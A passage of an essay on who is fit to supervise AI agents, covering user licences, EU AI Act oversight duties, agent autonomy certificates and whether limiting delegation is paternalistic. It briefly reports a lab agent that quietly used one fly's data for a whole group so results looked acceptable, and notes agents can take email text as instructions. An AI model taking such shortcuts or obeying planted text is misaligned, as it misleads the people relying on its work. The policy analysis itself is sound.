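A provider might also gain from a strict test. It could sell an automatic reviewer to people who fail, and blame those who pass for whatever the agent does later. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in a process mainly to absorb liability when they have no real control over the outcome. Publishing the pass mark, the error rates and the number of people shut out would make either kind of bias easier to detect. Alternatively, a public body could run the test.

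## Could training certificates or licences settle who is fit to supervise?

A company that sells agents has reasons to make its own test of users too easy or too strict. A school, an employer or a government could test people instead, and issue a certificate or licence to those who pass. The importance of that credential depends on who requires it.

Nobody has to hold a voluntary certificate, and a client or employer can ignore it. The British government's AI Skills Hub, for example, gives a digital badge to people who complete its short courses. An organisation can go further and require a credential before letting people use something it controls. PhysioNet, an MIT archive of medical data, shares its patient records only with researchers who have passed an online course. A licence is permission from the state, and acting without one is illegal, as with driving a car. Only a licence would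 bind someone who installs OpenClaw at home, because that person has no employer to require a credential.

### A driving licence for AI

A proposal for an "AI driver's licence", written when GPT-4o was among the most capable models, would make it unlawful to use an advanced AI system without a licence. Anyone with valid identification could take an online course on using such systems ethically and safely, then sit an online exam. The course and exam would take an estimated five to twelve hours. The licence would be cheap, require no background check, and last for life unless new models made retraining necessary.

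An international body such as ISO, which sets industrial standards, would decide what the exam must cover. Independent organisations would run the courses and exams, and governments would audit them. Companies offering advanced AI would have to check that their customers have a licence, and both companies and users would face penalties for breaking the rules.

The proposal is mainly meant to reduce deliberate misuse and carelessness inside organisations. It leaves the syllabus to later work, so we can't tell whether licence holders would be better at catching an agent's mistakes. A licensing course could teach our accountant that agents make things up and that she shouldn't give them her passwords, but it wouldn't show whether she would notice two swapped invoices.

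The proposal would also not cover most people who run agents at home. It defines advanced systems as those that EU law classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. An agent that tidies a personal inbox would normally not be classed as high-risk, even if it could delete every message.

The proposers expect the cheapest and most convenient courses to do best, and see this as an advantage of independent issuers. It is also a weakness, because an issuer that earns a fee from each candidate gains by making its exam easy, and candidates who only want access will look for the easiest exam.

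They do acknowledge that costly rules could push companies and users towards countries without them, and could strengthen existing monopolies. One critic predicts that committees and pressure groups would fill the exam with arbitrary rules and that businesses would use the licence to keep out competitors. The critic also objects to backing any such rule with force.

Even a cheap course takes time. If someone's time is worth $20 an hour, an eight-hour course costs them $160. If the course prevents a tenth of the losses from an agent's mistakes, a user who would otherwise lose $100 a year needs 16 years to recover the cost, while a business that would lose $5,000 a year recovers it in about four months. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a licence for everyone would be much harder to justify than one for people who use agents in risky work.

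### What European law asks of organisations

The EU AI Act already has rules about the competence of people who oversee AI, but they apply to organisations. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. Being aware of this tendency does little to correct it, because people adjust badly for their own overconfidence.

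Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A second check helps even when the first person misjudges their own ability, provided the two people don't tend to miss the same errors.

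The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to requiring a fit supervisor. It states that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It prescribes no exam, and the organisation decides who meets that description. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has the authority to stop a system, but it doesn't show whether they would know when to do so.

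Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law kept a weaker duty. Organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". EU legislators said a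 strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

*AI literacy*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI literacy duty covers contractors as well as employees, and ordinary chatbots as well as specialised systems. The duty has never required a certificate. Inside Privacy reported before the amendment that internal training records would be enough, although the European Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be.

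People who run an agent in their private lives have none of these duties. The definition of a "deployer" in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Our accountant's firm must support her AI literacy if she uses an agent at work, but nobody has to if she uses the same agent for her household budget. If she is self-employed and has no staff, she counts as a deployer herself, but it's unclear what a duty to support her staff would mean.

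The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended text. The exceptions include high-risk systems and those covered by the Act's transparency rules. Those rules might apply to an open-source agent that talks to people, but they wouldn't require its developers to check whether the person running it was competent.

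### Training without a test of whether it works

According to Velasco, Pal and Schneider's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), no other jurisdiction has a literacy duty this broad. The United States promotes AI education through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but doesn't make employers take part. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. China requires AI lessons in schools, and Beijing alone has enrolled about 1.8 million pupils. These programmes may increase people's knowledge of AI, but none of them determines who may run an agent.

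Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves the aim of Article 4. Companies mostly train people to be productive, so staff may learn to write good prompts without learning to recognise when a system's output is misleading. Anyone can sell a course, and completing one doesn't prove that an organisation has complied with the law. Researchers built the validated tests of AI literacy mainly for students and the general population, and have rarely checked more than their basic validity.

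They therefore advise governments to develop a valid measure before introducing certificates. For people who oversee high-risk systems, they recommend a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or whenever the system changes. The schedule is sensible, but without a valid measure it could mean repeating a bad assessment every year.

### Driving, drones and risky investments

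Driving tests are the obvious model. They typically check vision, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*. They don't measure maturity, which is one reason countries also set a minimum age.

Many places add graduated licensing, in which new drivers first drive with an experienced adult, then alone but with limits on night driving or young passengers, and finally without these limits. A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that crash rates among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year of such programmes. These rates were per head of population, so part of the fall came from 16-year-olds driving less.

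Scott Masten and colleagues compared fatal crashes across American states in the same year. Under licensing programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds, with no clear difference for 16- to 19-year-olds as a group. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and others may have reached 18 with less practice.

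Another Cochrane review, by Katharine Ker and colleagues, combined trials of extra education for drivers who already had a licence. Those who took it had about 2% fewer crashes, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Limits on what new drivers may do therefore seem better supported than more teaching.

Capability-gated permissions would widen in stages, as a learner driver's do. But a person using an agent at home usually has no equivalent of the qualified driver who sits beside a learner. Hours of practice would also be a poor basis for moving up a stage, since experience with agents didn't predict who caught silent defects.

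Drones are a closer comparison, because anyone can buy one and learn alone. In the EU, pilots of many small drones take an online course and a 40-question multiple-choice exam. To fly certain heavier drones nearer to bystanders, they must pass a second written exam and declare that they have practised on their own. The regulator therefore tests their knowledge but takes their word for their flying skill. In the United States, people who fly for fun take a safety test that nobody fails, because they can correct their wrong answers until all are right.

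The drone tests can't identify skilled pilots, but they ensure that people have seen the rules once. A similar test could be worth giving to new users of AI agents, who may never have heard that an agent can mistake text in a stranger's email for an instruction. The number of accidents the drone tests prevent is hard to estimate, because regulators introduced them alongside registration and limits on where people may fly.

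EU investment law deals with customers who overrate themselves. Before selling a complex product without advice, a broker must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, advises brokers not to rely too heavily on customers' self-assessments. For example, a broker should ask which products a customer has traded instead of whether they feel experienced enough. If the answers suggest that the product isn't appropriate, the broker must warn the customer, who can usually still buy it.

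This appropriateness test didn't prevent widespread losses on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, often made with borrowed money. In 2018, ESMA reported that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on them. Losses might have been worse without the test, and people can lose a bet they understand. But ESMA decided that questions and warnings weren't enough, so it limited how much customers could borrow for each bet and stopped them from losing more than they had in their accounts. These limits protected customers whatever they thought of their own abilities.

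### Does licensing improve the work?

In *Occupational Licensing* (2015), the White House reviewed research on whether licensing an occupation improves the service customers get. Stricter licensing was linked to better quality in only two of 12 studies, and to higher prices in nine of 11. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, for example, examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with tougher licensing for dentists didn't have healthier teeth, although dental work cost more in those states.

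Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. The midwifery laws set basic requirements where there had been none, whereas much of the other research compares strict licensing with looser licensing. Introducing a basic test may therefore do more good than making an existing one harder.

Quality is also difficult to measure. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home services and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with happier customers. However, a homeowner can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will fail in ten years. Customer ratings don't capture the hidden defects that a licence might prevent, and neither does an agent user's satisfaction.

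All this research concerns people who sell a service to others. A licence can protect a patient who cannot judge a dentist's competence, but someone who runs an agent at home is often the person its mistakes hurt most.

### Why supervision is harder to license

A driving examiner can sit in the car and watch the candidate drive, but an examiner for agent supervision would have to use either a very long series of planted errors or a written exam that measures only knowledge. A test built into the software would have the same two options.

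The exam would also go out of date quickly. A course written in the spring of 2026 might have taught Claude Code users how to answer approval prompts, but in August Anthropic made automatic review the default for most new sessions. An EU drone certificate lasts five years, and the proposed AI licence could last a lifetime. Frequent renewal would keep the licence current, but it would take up holders' time and add fees.

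The variety of tasks is a bigger obstacle. The AI driver's licence proposal recommends a single licence over separate classes because it would be simpler and quicker to introduce. But the accountant can supervise ledger work well and server work badly, so a single licence would either let her do both or stop her from doing either. Separate licences for bookkeeping, servers, travel, medical advice and everything else that people delegate would need an enormous number of exams.

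Existing qualifications could partly settle who is fit to supervise. Subject knowledge seems to predict good results better than experience with agents does, so an employer could sensibly require an accounting qualification for anyone who supervises an agent's bookkeeping. The employer would still need to check the supervisor's work, since skilled people miss silent defects too.

A state that created a licence would have to enforce it. Police can stop a car and ask for the driver's papers, but OpenClaw runs on users' own computers, and they don't have to buy it from anyone. The state could require companies that provide AI models to check their customers' licences, which would catch unlicensed users who connect OpenClaw to a commercial model but not those who run a downloadable model at home.

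Websites could check licences instead. An American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would give agents a way into large online platforms separate from the one people use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. A website might not be able to tell such an agent from the user, let alone check whether the user has a licence.

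### Certifying the agent

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would set requirements for agents and the companies that provide them, but wouldn't require users to pass any test. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and certify that they met duties such as following users' instructions and keeping records that others can audit. If a recognised body had certified an agent, the law would presume that the agent complied unless someone proved otherwise. The bill is still before a Senate committee.

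An agent is easier to test than the person supervising it. A laboratory can give an agent thousands of tasks with known answers, while a person might need years to encounter enough planted errors for a fair score. The agent's result also applies to everyone who uses that agent in the same way.

Researchers have suggested similar tests for self-driving vehicles. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Science Robotics, 2026) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* describes an "Autonomous Driver Licence" that tests automated vehicles on country roads, on motorways and in Munich's city traffic. Henry Liu, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, has also proposed a driver's test, but he acknowledged that no test could prevent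 every crash (Transport Topics, *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*).

More trust would help people who avoid a safe system, but it could harm those who already check too little. A driver who hears that the car is licensed may pay less attention to the road, even if the car still needs someone ready to take over.

Graduated licences also work differently for software than for people. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, also at the University of Michigan, considered such licences for driverless cars. As Fortune (2015) explains, a teenager who practises in good weather may get better at driving in bad weather, but a car of that period would improve only when its manufacturer updated the software. An AI agent may likewise need a new test after an update, even if the old version had worked well for a long time.

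The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would expire in that way. A third party, such as a government institute, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates with a particular set of tools in a particular setting. If the developer changed any of these, the certificate would need renewing. The table shows how much each level leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still has to do |
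|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divide up the work and take over when the agent goes wrong |
| 3 | Consultant | Give the agent advice and preferences when it asks |
| 4 | Approver | Approve important actions and help when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and switch the agent off in an emergency |

The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below its certified level. With a level 4 certificate, the accountant could therefore be confident that her agent will ask before taking an important action, but not that she will give the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Feng and colleagues list users approving without thinking as an open question.

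To find an agent's level, they suggest testing it first without a user's help, then adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The level would depend on who was helping. Suppose an agent gets 80% of tasks right alone and the chosen rate is 90%. With an approver who catches half of its mistakes and gets them corrected, it reaches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% and qualifies for level 4. A customer who catches only a fifth of the mistakes would get 84% from the same certified agent.

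Owners also modify their personal agents. Each skill an OpenClaw user installs gives the agent new instructions or tools, so a certificate for the original version might be out of date within hours. With tens of thousands of skills available, nobody could test every combination. A developer could certify a locked version, but users would then have to decide whether to unlock it.

Certificates would be more useful if they covered the supervisor as well as the agent. The certificate in the example could record that the agent reached 90% with an approver who caught half of its mistakes, and list the kinds of mistake the approver caught. The accountant would then know what standard she had to meet. She still wouldn't know whether she met it, but she could try some of the test tasks to find out.

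## Is it paternalistic to limit what people may let their agents do?

Suppose our accountant tries ten of those test tasks, misses the mistake in seven, and still wants the agent to pay her household bills. A software restriction or a law that stops her takes the decision away from an adult who thinks she can handle it. People call such rules paternalistic, usually as a complaint. Whether the complaint is fair depends mostly on whose money is at risk and how well she understood that risk when she chose it.

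Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for that person's own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines it more strictly as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because of a belief that doing so will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good.

Many limits on agents don't meet at least one of these conditions for paternalism. A payment cap barely interferes with a user's choices if she can lift it in two clicks. A user who sets a cap on Monday so that she can't raise it late on Friday has consented to it. A company that blocks bank transfers because it fears lawsuits is protecting itself, so the block isn't paternalistic, even though it restricts the user just as much.

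A company also has more freedom than a government to set such limits. If it leaves a feature out of its agent, it doesn't force anyone to do anything, and customers can buy a different agent. This defence is weaker if every large provider sets the same limit, or if a customer has already built her work around the product.

### Her own mail and her clients' records

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against paternalism. Under Mill's harm principle, society may coerce competent adults only to stop them from harming others. A person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for coercion, though others may argue or plead with them.

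Suppose a freelancer lets an agent sort her own mail, and there is a 10% chance each year that it destroys something worth $2,000 to her. The expected loss is $200 a year, and she bears all of it. She then gives the agent the records of her 40 clients, which creates a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs each client $500. The expected loss from a leak is also $200 a year (0.01 × 40 × $500), but her clients bear it.

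It is paternalistic to keep a user's agent out of her mail for her own sake, but not to keep it out of her clients' records, because that protects people who never chose the risk. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill writes that people may do as they please in their own affairs, but not in "acting for another".

The second rule may still be a bad one. Mill points out that although only harm to others can justify interference, it doesn't always justify it. Suppose a ban costs the freelancer $3,000 a year in extra work and saves her clients $200. If she could prevent three-quarters of her clients' loss by stripping names and account numbers from the records for $100 a year, the ban would be disproportionate, even though it isn't paternalistic.

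The clients could also agree to the risk, perhaps in return for lower fees. If they understand it, a rule that still forbids the arrangement protects them from their own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism, because the rule restricts one person (the freelancer) for the good of others who have consented.

Few uses of an agent affect only the user. The freelancer's mailbox contains other people's messages, and an agent with access to it could send those people nonsense or forward their secrets. Mill admits that nearly everything we do affects somebody. He would let society intervene when an act poses "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public, but would have it tolerate vaguer and more remote effects for the sake of freedom. By that standard, letting an agent send email concerns other people much more directly than letting it sort email.

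### The unsafe bridge

Mill allows force for a person's own good in one case. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the harm is a risk rather than a certainty, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide.

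An agent is nearly always this second kind of danger, since most of its jobs go well. Mill would therefore presumably have us warn the user and then let them proceed. But he makes an exception for children, the delirious, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking properly. Someone who has clicked "allow" sixty times in an afternoon may be in a similar state. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands. Even Mill might accept a forced pause after that many prompts.

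Joel Feinberg developed ideas like these into a general theory. Richard Arneson explains and criticises it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. At least in criminal law, Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which protects competent adults only from choices that aren't voluntary enough, and rejected hard paternalism, which protects them even from fully voluntary choices.

On Feinberg's account, duress, strong emotion, bad reasoning and mistakes about relevant facts all make a choice less voluntary. A choice has to be more voluntary when the harm it risks is large or irreversible.

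How well a user can catch an agent's mistakes is a question of fact, and the answer can matter a great deal to her decision. The user in the earlier example saved $20 by delegating, and she put the chance of an uncaught mistake at 10% when it was really 40%. If a mistake cost $100, she wouldn't have delegated had she known the true figure, so like the man on the bridge, she isn't getting what she meant to choose. If a mistake cost only $30, she would have delegated anyway, and her error is no reason to step in.

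Philosophers disagree about whether such errors make a choice less autonomous. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses a woman who refuses to store anything that belonged to a dictator. She agrees to look after a friend's antique skis, and neither of them knows that the skis were Stalin's. On the standard view, her ignorance means that she wasn't fully autonomous when she agreed, because she never decided to store a dictator's skis. Taylor argues that she was autonomous, but that her ignorance can undermine her consent.

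If the standard view is right, an overconfident user's choice isn't fully her own, which gives some reason to interfere with it. If Taylor is right, the choice is still hers, but a company can't rely on it as much. When a user who badly overrates her skill answers "yes" in OpenClaw's old setup program, her answer is weak evidence that she agreed to bear the losses.

### Would this justify interfering with everyone?

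People overrate themselves when they start restaurants, climb mountains and write novels. If overconfidence made a choice involuntary, the state could stop a large share of what adults do. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) makes a related criticism of Feinberg, although she favours more paternalism than he did. She points out that his category of involuntary acts includes many we would normally call voluntary, such as those of people who are willing but aren't thinking very clearly.

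The same reasoning could extend to politics. *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy* argues that the usual case for restricting what people consume, for their own good, also supports restricting how they vote (epistocracy is rule by the knowledgeable). It concludes that paternalists must accept either less interference with consumption or more with voting. Someone who wants to restrict agents because people misjudge their own competence should be able to explain why the same argument doesn't justify restricting voting.

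The answer depends partly on whether users are unaware of a danger or overrate their ability to deal with it. A man who steps onto a rotten bridge without knowing it is rotten hasn't chosen any risk. If he knows but overrates his balance, he has chosen a risk, though he has misjudged its size. Some of the Claude Code users who let their agent run any Python program may not have realised that such a program can delete files, and users in that position need to be told. The case for stopping an engineer who knows this and trusts herself to notice in time is much weaker, because adults take gambles of that sort all the time.

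Soft paternalism also has a built-in limit. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is largely involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A short test before an agent gets access to a savings account could be justified as a way of finding out. If the accountant catches three planted errors out of ten, her true catch rate is probably between 11% and 60%. That range is too wide to grade her, but if she thought she caught 90%, it suggests she overestimated herself.

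Once a user has seen and understood the result of a competence test, she no longer has the mistaken belief that made her choice less than voluntary. If she still wants to go ahead with her own money, only a hard paternalist would stop her. So a mistaken belief in one's own competence can justify making people find out how competent they are, and perhaps making them wait while they do, but it doesn't justify locking them out permanently. But people may see the result and disregard it, as Kruger and Dunning's weakest students did when they saw better work than their own.

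### What people lose when others decide for them

Mill thought that choosing for oneself was part of living well, even when somebody else would have chosen better. People use observation, judgement and self-control when they choose, and these powers are "improved only by being used". Users exercise them when they decide what to delegate, get it slightly wrong and adjust, which they can't do if every decision is already built into the software.

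Mill's argument supports a person's right to decide how much of her life to hand over to an agent, but it doesn't favour agents as such. In the same chapter, he imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and he thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. Someone who hands over all her correspondence may be getting less practice at judgement than someone whose agent is locked.

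He also argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. The research on self-assessment does not contradict most of that. The accountant knows how much she would mind losing her old emails and how badly she needs a free evening. She knows much less about how many mistakes she misses, and an outsider with test results might know more. That suggests that others should measure the risk and she should decide whether it is worth taking.

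People learn from mistakes only if they discover them and can recover from them. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment fixed more defects after seeing their early results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. If swapped invoices are never discovered, nobody learns from them. The value of learning is therefore a good reason to let people make small, reversible mistakes and to show them what went wrong, but a poor reason to let them risk ruin.

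Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, argues that paternalism is wrong because of its motive. On her account, paternalists substitute their judgement for another person's, about matters that are properly that person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. This can be insulting even if it does no harm. For example, it is insulting for an agent to tell a competent adult "we don't think you can be trusted with your own calendar", even if the restriction improves her scheduling.

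The charge of paternalism is strongest against rules based on a stereotype, such as one that bars people over 70 from giving an agent access to their bank accounts. It is weaker when the judgement is based on something the person did. If an accountant missed seven out of ten errors, telling her so isn't disrespectful, and hiding it to spare her feelings might be. Deciding for her what to do about it would be disrespectful.

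### Predictable mistakes

Conly asks us to imagine somebody about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink. Most of us would grab his arm, even if we had told him what it was and he refused to believe us. She thinks many ordinary choices are like this, because people make errors of reasoning that keep them from their own goals, and information often doesn't help. She writes that if public education about smoking were effective, there would be no new smokers.

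Her argument fits agents quite well, because the disagreement is rarely about what the user wants. No user wants an agent to delete the wrong folder, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interference with mistaken means weak paternalism, and interference with mistaken or irrational ends strong paternalism. Stopping people from using bad means to reach their own goals is easier to defend than telling them to want something else.

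Conly sees no natural line between permissible and impermissible paternalism, and would weigh benefits and drawbacks in each case. Researchers have decades of data on the harm from smoking, but nobody has measured how much money or time ordinary users lose by supervising agents badly, so most of the figures in such a comparison would be guesses.

Her argument also supports competence tests less than it first seems to. She says the weaknesses she describes give no group a claim to power over another, because everyone has them. That favours a rule that applies to all users, such as a cap on automatic payments, over a test that sorts people into those who may decide for themselves and those who may not.

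Arneson rejects the idea that the right to decide for oneself is absolute. He argues that any right covers trivial cases as well as grave ones; the right to property, for example, covers even a spare shirt button. A seat belt law and a law that dictates every detail of one's religious life are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law interferes far less. He thinks it is fanatical to forbid paternalism even when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. It is hard to object to a ten-second pause before an agent permanently deletes twenty years of family photographs, even if the user finds it annoying.

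Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a way to find such cases in 2003. They called a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little or nothing. In simplified form, the average gain per person is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is what the policy gains each of them, and C is what it costs each of the others. The full version also counts the cost of running the policy and any change in companies' profits.

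Suppose 5% of requests to delete a large folder are mistakes that cost $400 each. An hour's delay saves mistaken users $200 on average, because half of them notice in time, and costs the others $2 each. The average gain is 0.05 × $200 − 0.95 × $2 = $8.10 per request. A ban on deletion by agents would prevent every mistake but cost the others $30 each in manual work, so the average gain would be 0.05 × $400 − 0.95 × $30 = −$8.50. The ban prevents more mistakes than the delay but does more harm than good because of its cost to competent users. These numbers are invented, and the ban would do more good than harm if mistakes were sufficiently common or expensive.

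### From warnings to bans

The table lists five ways to limit what people do with agents, roughly in order of how much each interferes.

| Measure | What it does to the user's choice | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds information | The warning is true, and people understand it |
| Default | Sets a starting point that the user can change | Most users do better with it, and changing it is easy |
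| Delay | Makes the user wait | Enough people change their minds to justify everyone's wait |
| Gated permission | Blocks the action until the user shows ability | The test predicts who catches real mistakes in that kind of work, and it beats a simple cap |
| Ban | Removes the option | The harm is serious, milder measures have failed, and few people lose something valuable |

Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he has bought. A true warning imposes so little on people that it needs little evidence to justify it. But a company that relies on a warning to keep people safe should be able to show that the warning changes what they do.

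Defaults are more controversial because they work partly through inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a default exploits a flaw in people's thinking, often without their noticing. It also describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default stayed just as effective when people learned that it was meant to influence them. An agent's developers could therefore tell users that they have switched on confirmation for deletions because most people leave such settings alone, probably without making the default less effective.

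The order of the table isn't fixed, because the size of a measure matters as well as its type. A week's delay interferes more than a five-minute test. A default that users can change only by editing a hidden file is in practice a gate. Mill made the same point about taxes on alcohol, which he said were a prohibition for anyone who couldn't afford the higher price.

He thought that requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to buy poison for honest purposes. He preferred a register in which the seller wrote down who bought what, when and why. The buyer could still get the poison but would find it harder to misuse it undetected. An agent's log could do a similar job for client records by showing what access the freelancer granted and what the agent did with it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*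 (2026) notes that the AI AGENT Act would require such records, along with user permissions that are limited in scope and revocable. A log mostly helps after the damage is done, so it suits losses that money can repair.

### A test that shuts out the experts

Of the first four measures, gates need the most careful evidence because they can exclude people who would have supervised well. Agents write scripts and programmers design the tests, so it is tempting to test for coding skill.

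Suppose 1,000 people want an agent to reconcile their accounts, and 400 of them could supervise it competently. Of those 400, 100 can code, as can 150 of the other 600. A coding test would admit 250 people, of whom 150, or 60%, would be incompetent at this task. That is the same share as among all 1,000 applicants, so people who passed would be no more likely to be competent than applicants in general. The test would also exclude 300 of the 400 competent people, including our accountant. Coding skill might be more closely related to competence in reality than in this invented example, but non-programmers in the coding-session data succeeded nearly as often as people in software jobs.

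*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case where knowledge of the subject exposed an agent's mistake. In a computational biology laboratory, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range, and the researchers at first counted the task as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

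A programmer could have read that code and found no bug, because the mistake was in the science. The laboratory also ran into errors that are much easier to catch with some knowledge of code. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a single video frame while the graph still looks plausible. A fair test of people's ability to supervise this work would give them faulty analyses of flies and let them find the faults in whatever way they could.

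Exclusion also harms some people more than others. A blind user who relies on an agent to get through badly designed websites loses far more by failing a competence test than someone who uses an agent to save ten minutes. Looking only at the average harm can hide this difference, so people who design these tests should check who fails and what those users can no longer do.

### Who is in a position to decide?

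Someone has to apply even a good rule. Andrew Cohen's review of Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* summarises a common liberal complaint that paternalism gives power over our choices to people who seldom deserve it, often abuse it and rarely apply it correctly. An agent's provider has the data but also has a product to sell. A government is more accountable to the public but slower to notice when a test is out of date. An employer has a good claim to decide what agents may do with its own ledger, but almost no claim over its staff's private email.

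Passi and Singh question whether the user is the right person to restrict. They argue that companies and policymakers treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise. They quote OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT's agent mode, which assured customers that "you're always in control". When something goes wrong, the user takes the blame for a failure that others shaped. Passi and Singh borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

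They argue that to intervene in time, users need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

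If the record of an agent's work is unreadable, even a skilled user will fail to supervise the agent. Restricting her would blame her for a design fault and let the provider avoid much of the responsibility for it. Before a provider restricts individual users, it should have to show that competent people can supervise the product in its current form. If they can't, the fair remedy is to change or restrict the product for everybody.

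Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and from interviews, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their remedies also depend on organisations that can give supervisors time, training and authority. Someone using an agent at home has no such organisation, so more is left to the company that built the agent.

### Making someone pay instead

Liability can discourage bad supervision without stopping anyone in advance. If a freelancer must compensate her clients for a data leak, she has a reason to be careful, and nobody needs to test her competence first.

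However, liability works badly on people who misjudge themselves, because they decide how much to spend on precautions using their own estimate of the risk. Suppose a user would have to pay $10,000 for a leak, and she thinks the chance of one is 0.1% when it is really 1%. She will spend up to $10 on precautions when she should spend up to $100.

Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer sets the price and has its own money at stake. If it charges $130 for cover, or $40 to freelancers who remove clients' names first, a freelancer has a reason to remove the names even if she is sure she will never need to claim. The price gives her an outside estimate of her risk, and she can still go ahead. That estimate would be only as good as the insurer's data, and insurers learn little about defects that nobody reports. High premiums would also shut out people who can't afford them,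 which was Mill's objection to the tax on drink.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) borrows a liability model from British law on self-driving vehicles. While a vehicle is driving itself, the person inside is not responsible for how it drives. An insurer compensates the victims quickly and then recovers the money from whoever could best have prevented the harm. Interface suggests a similar approach for agents. The user would be mainly liable when the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the developer would bear more of the liability as the agent becomes more independent.

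This would make it harder for companies to shift blame for an agent's mistakes onto customers. But courts may struggle to work out which company caused a mistake when one built the model, another built the agent and a third supplied an add-on. Legal scholars disagree about how much the law must change. According to The Regulatory Review, Maarten Herbosch thinks targeted refinements to existing law would be enough. Christina Lee argues that developers fall outside the categories of agency law (the law on acting for another person), so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users.

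Putting more liability on developers could also lead them to restrict users more. A company that has to pay for every bad transfer may forbid transfers, or allow them only to people who pass a test. Its motive would be to protect itself, so it wouldn't be acting paternalistically by Dworkin's definition, though the accountant would find the restriction just as irritating.

### Appeals and overrides

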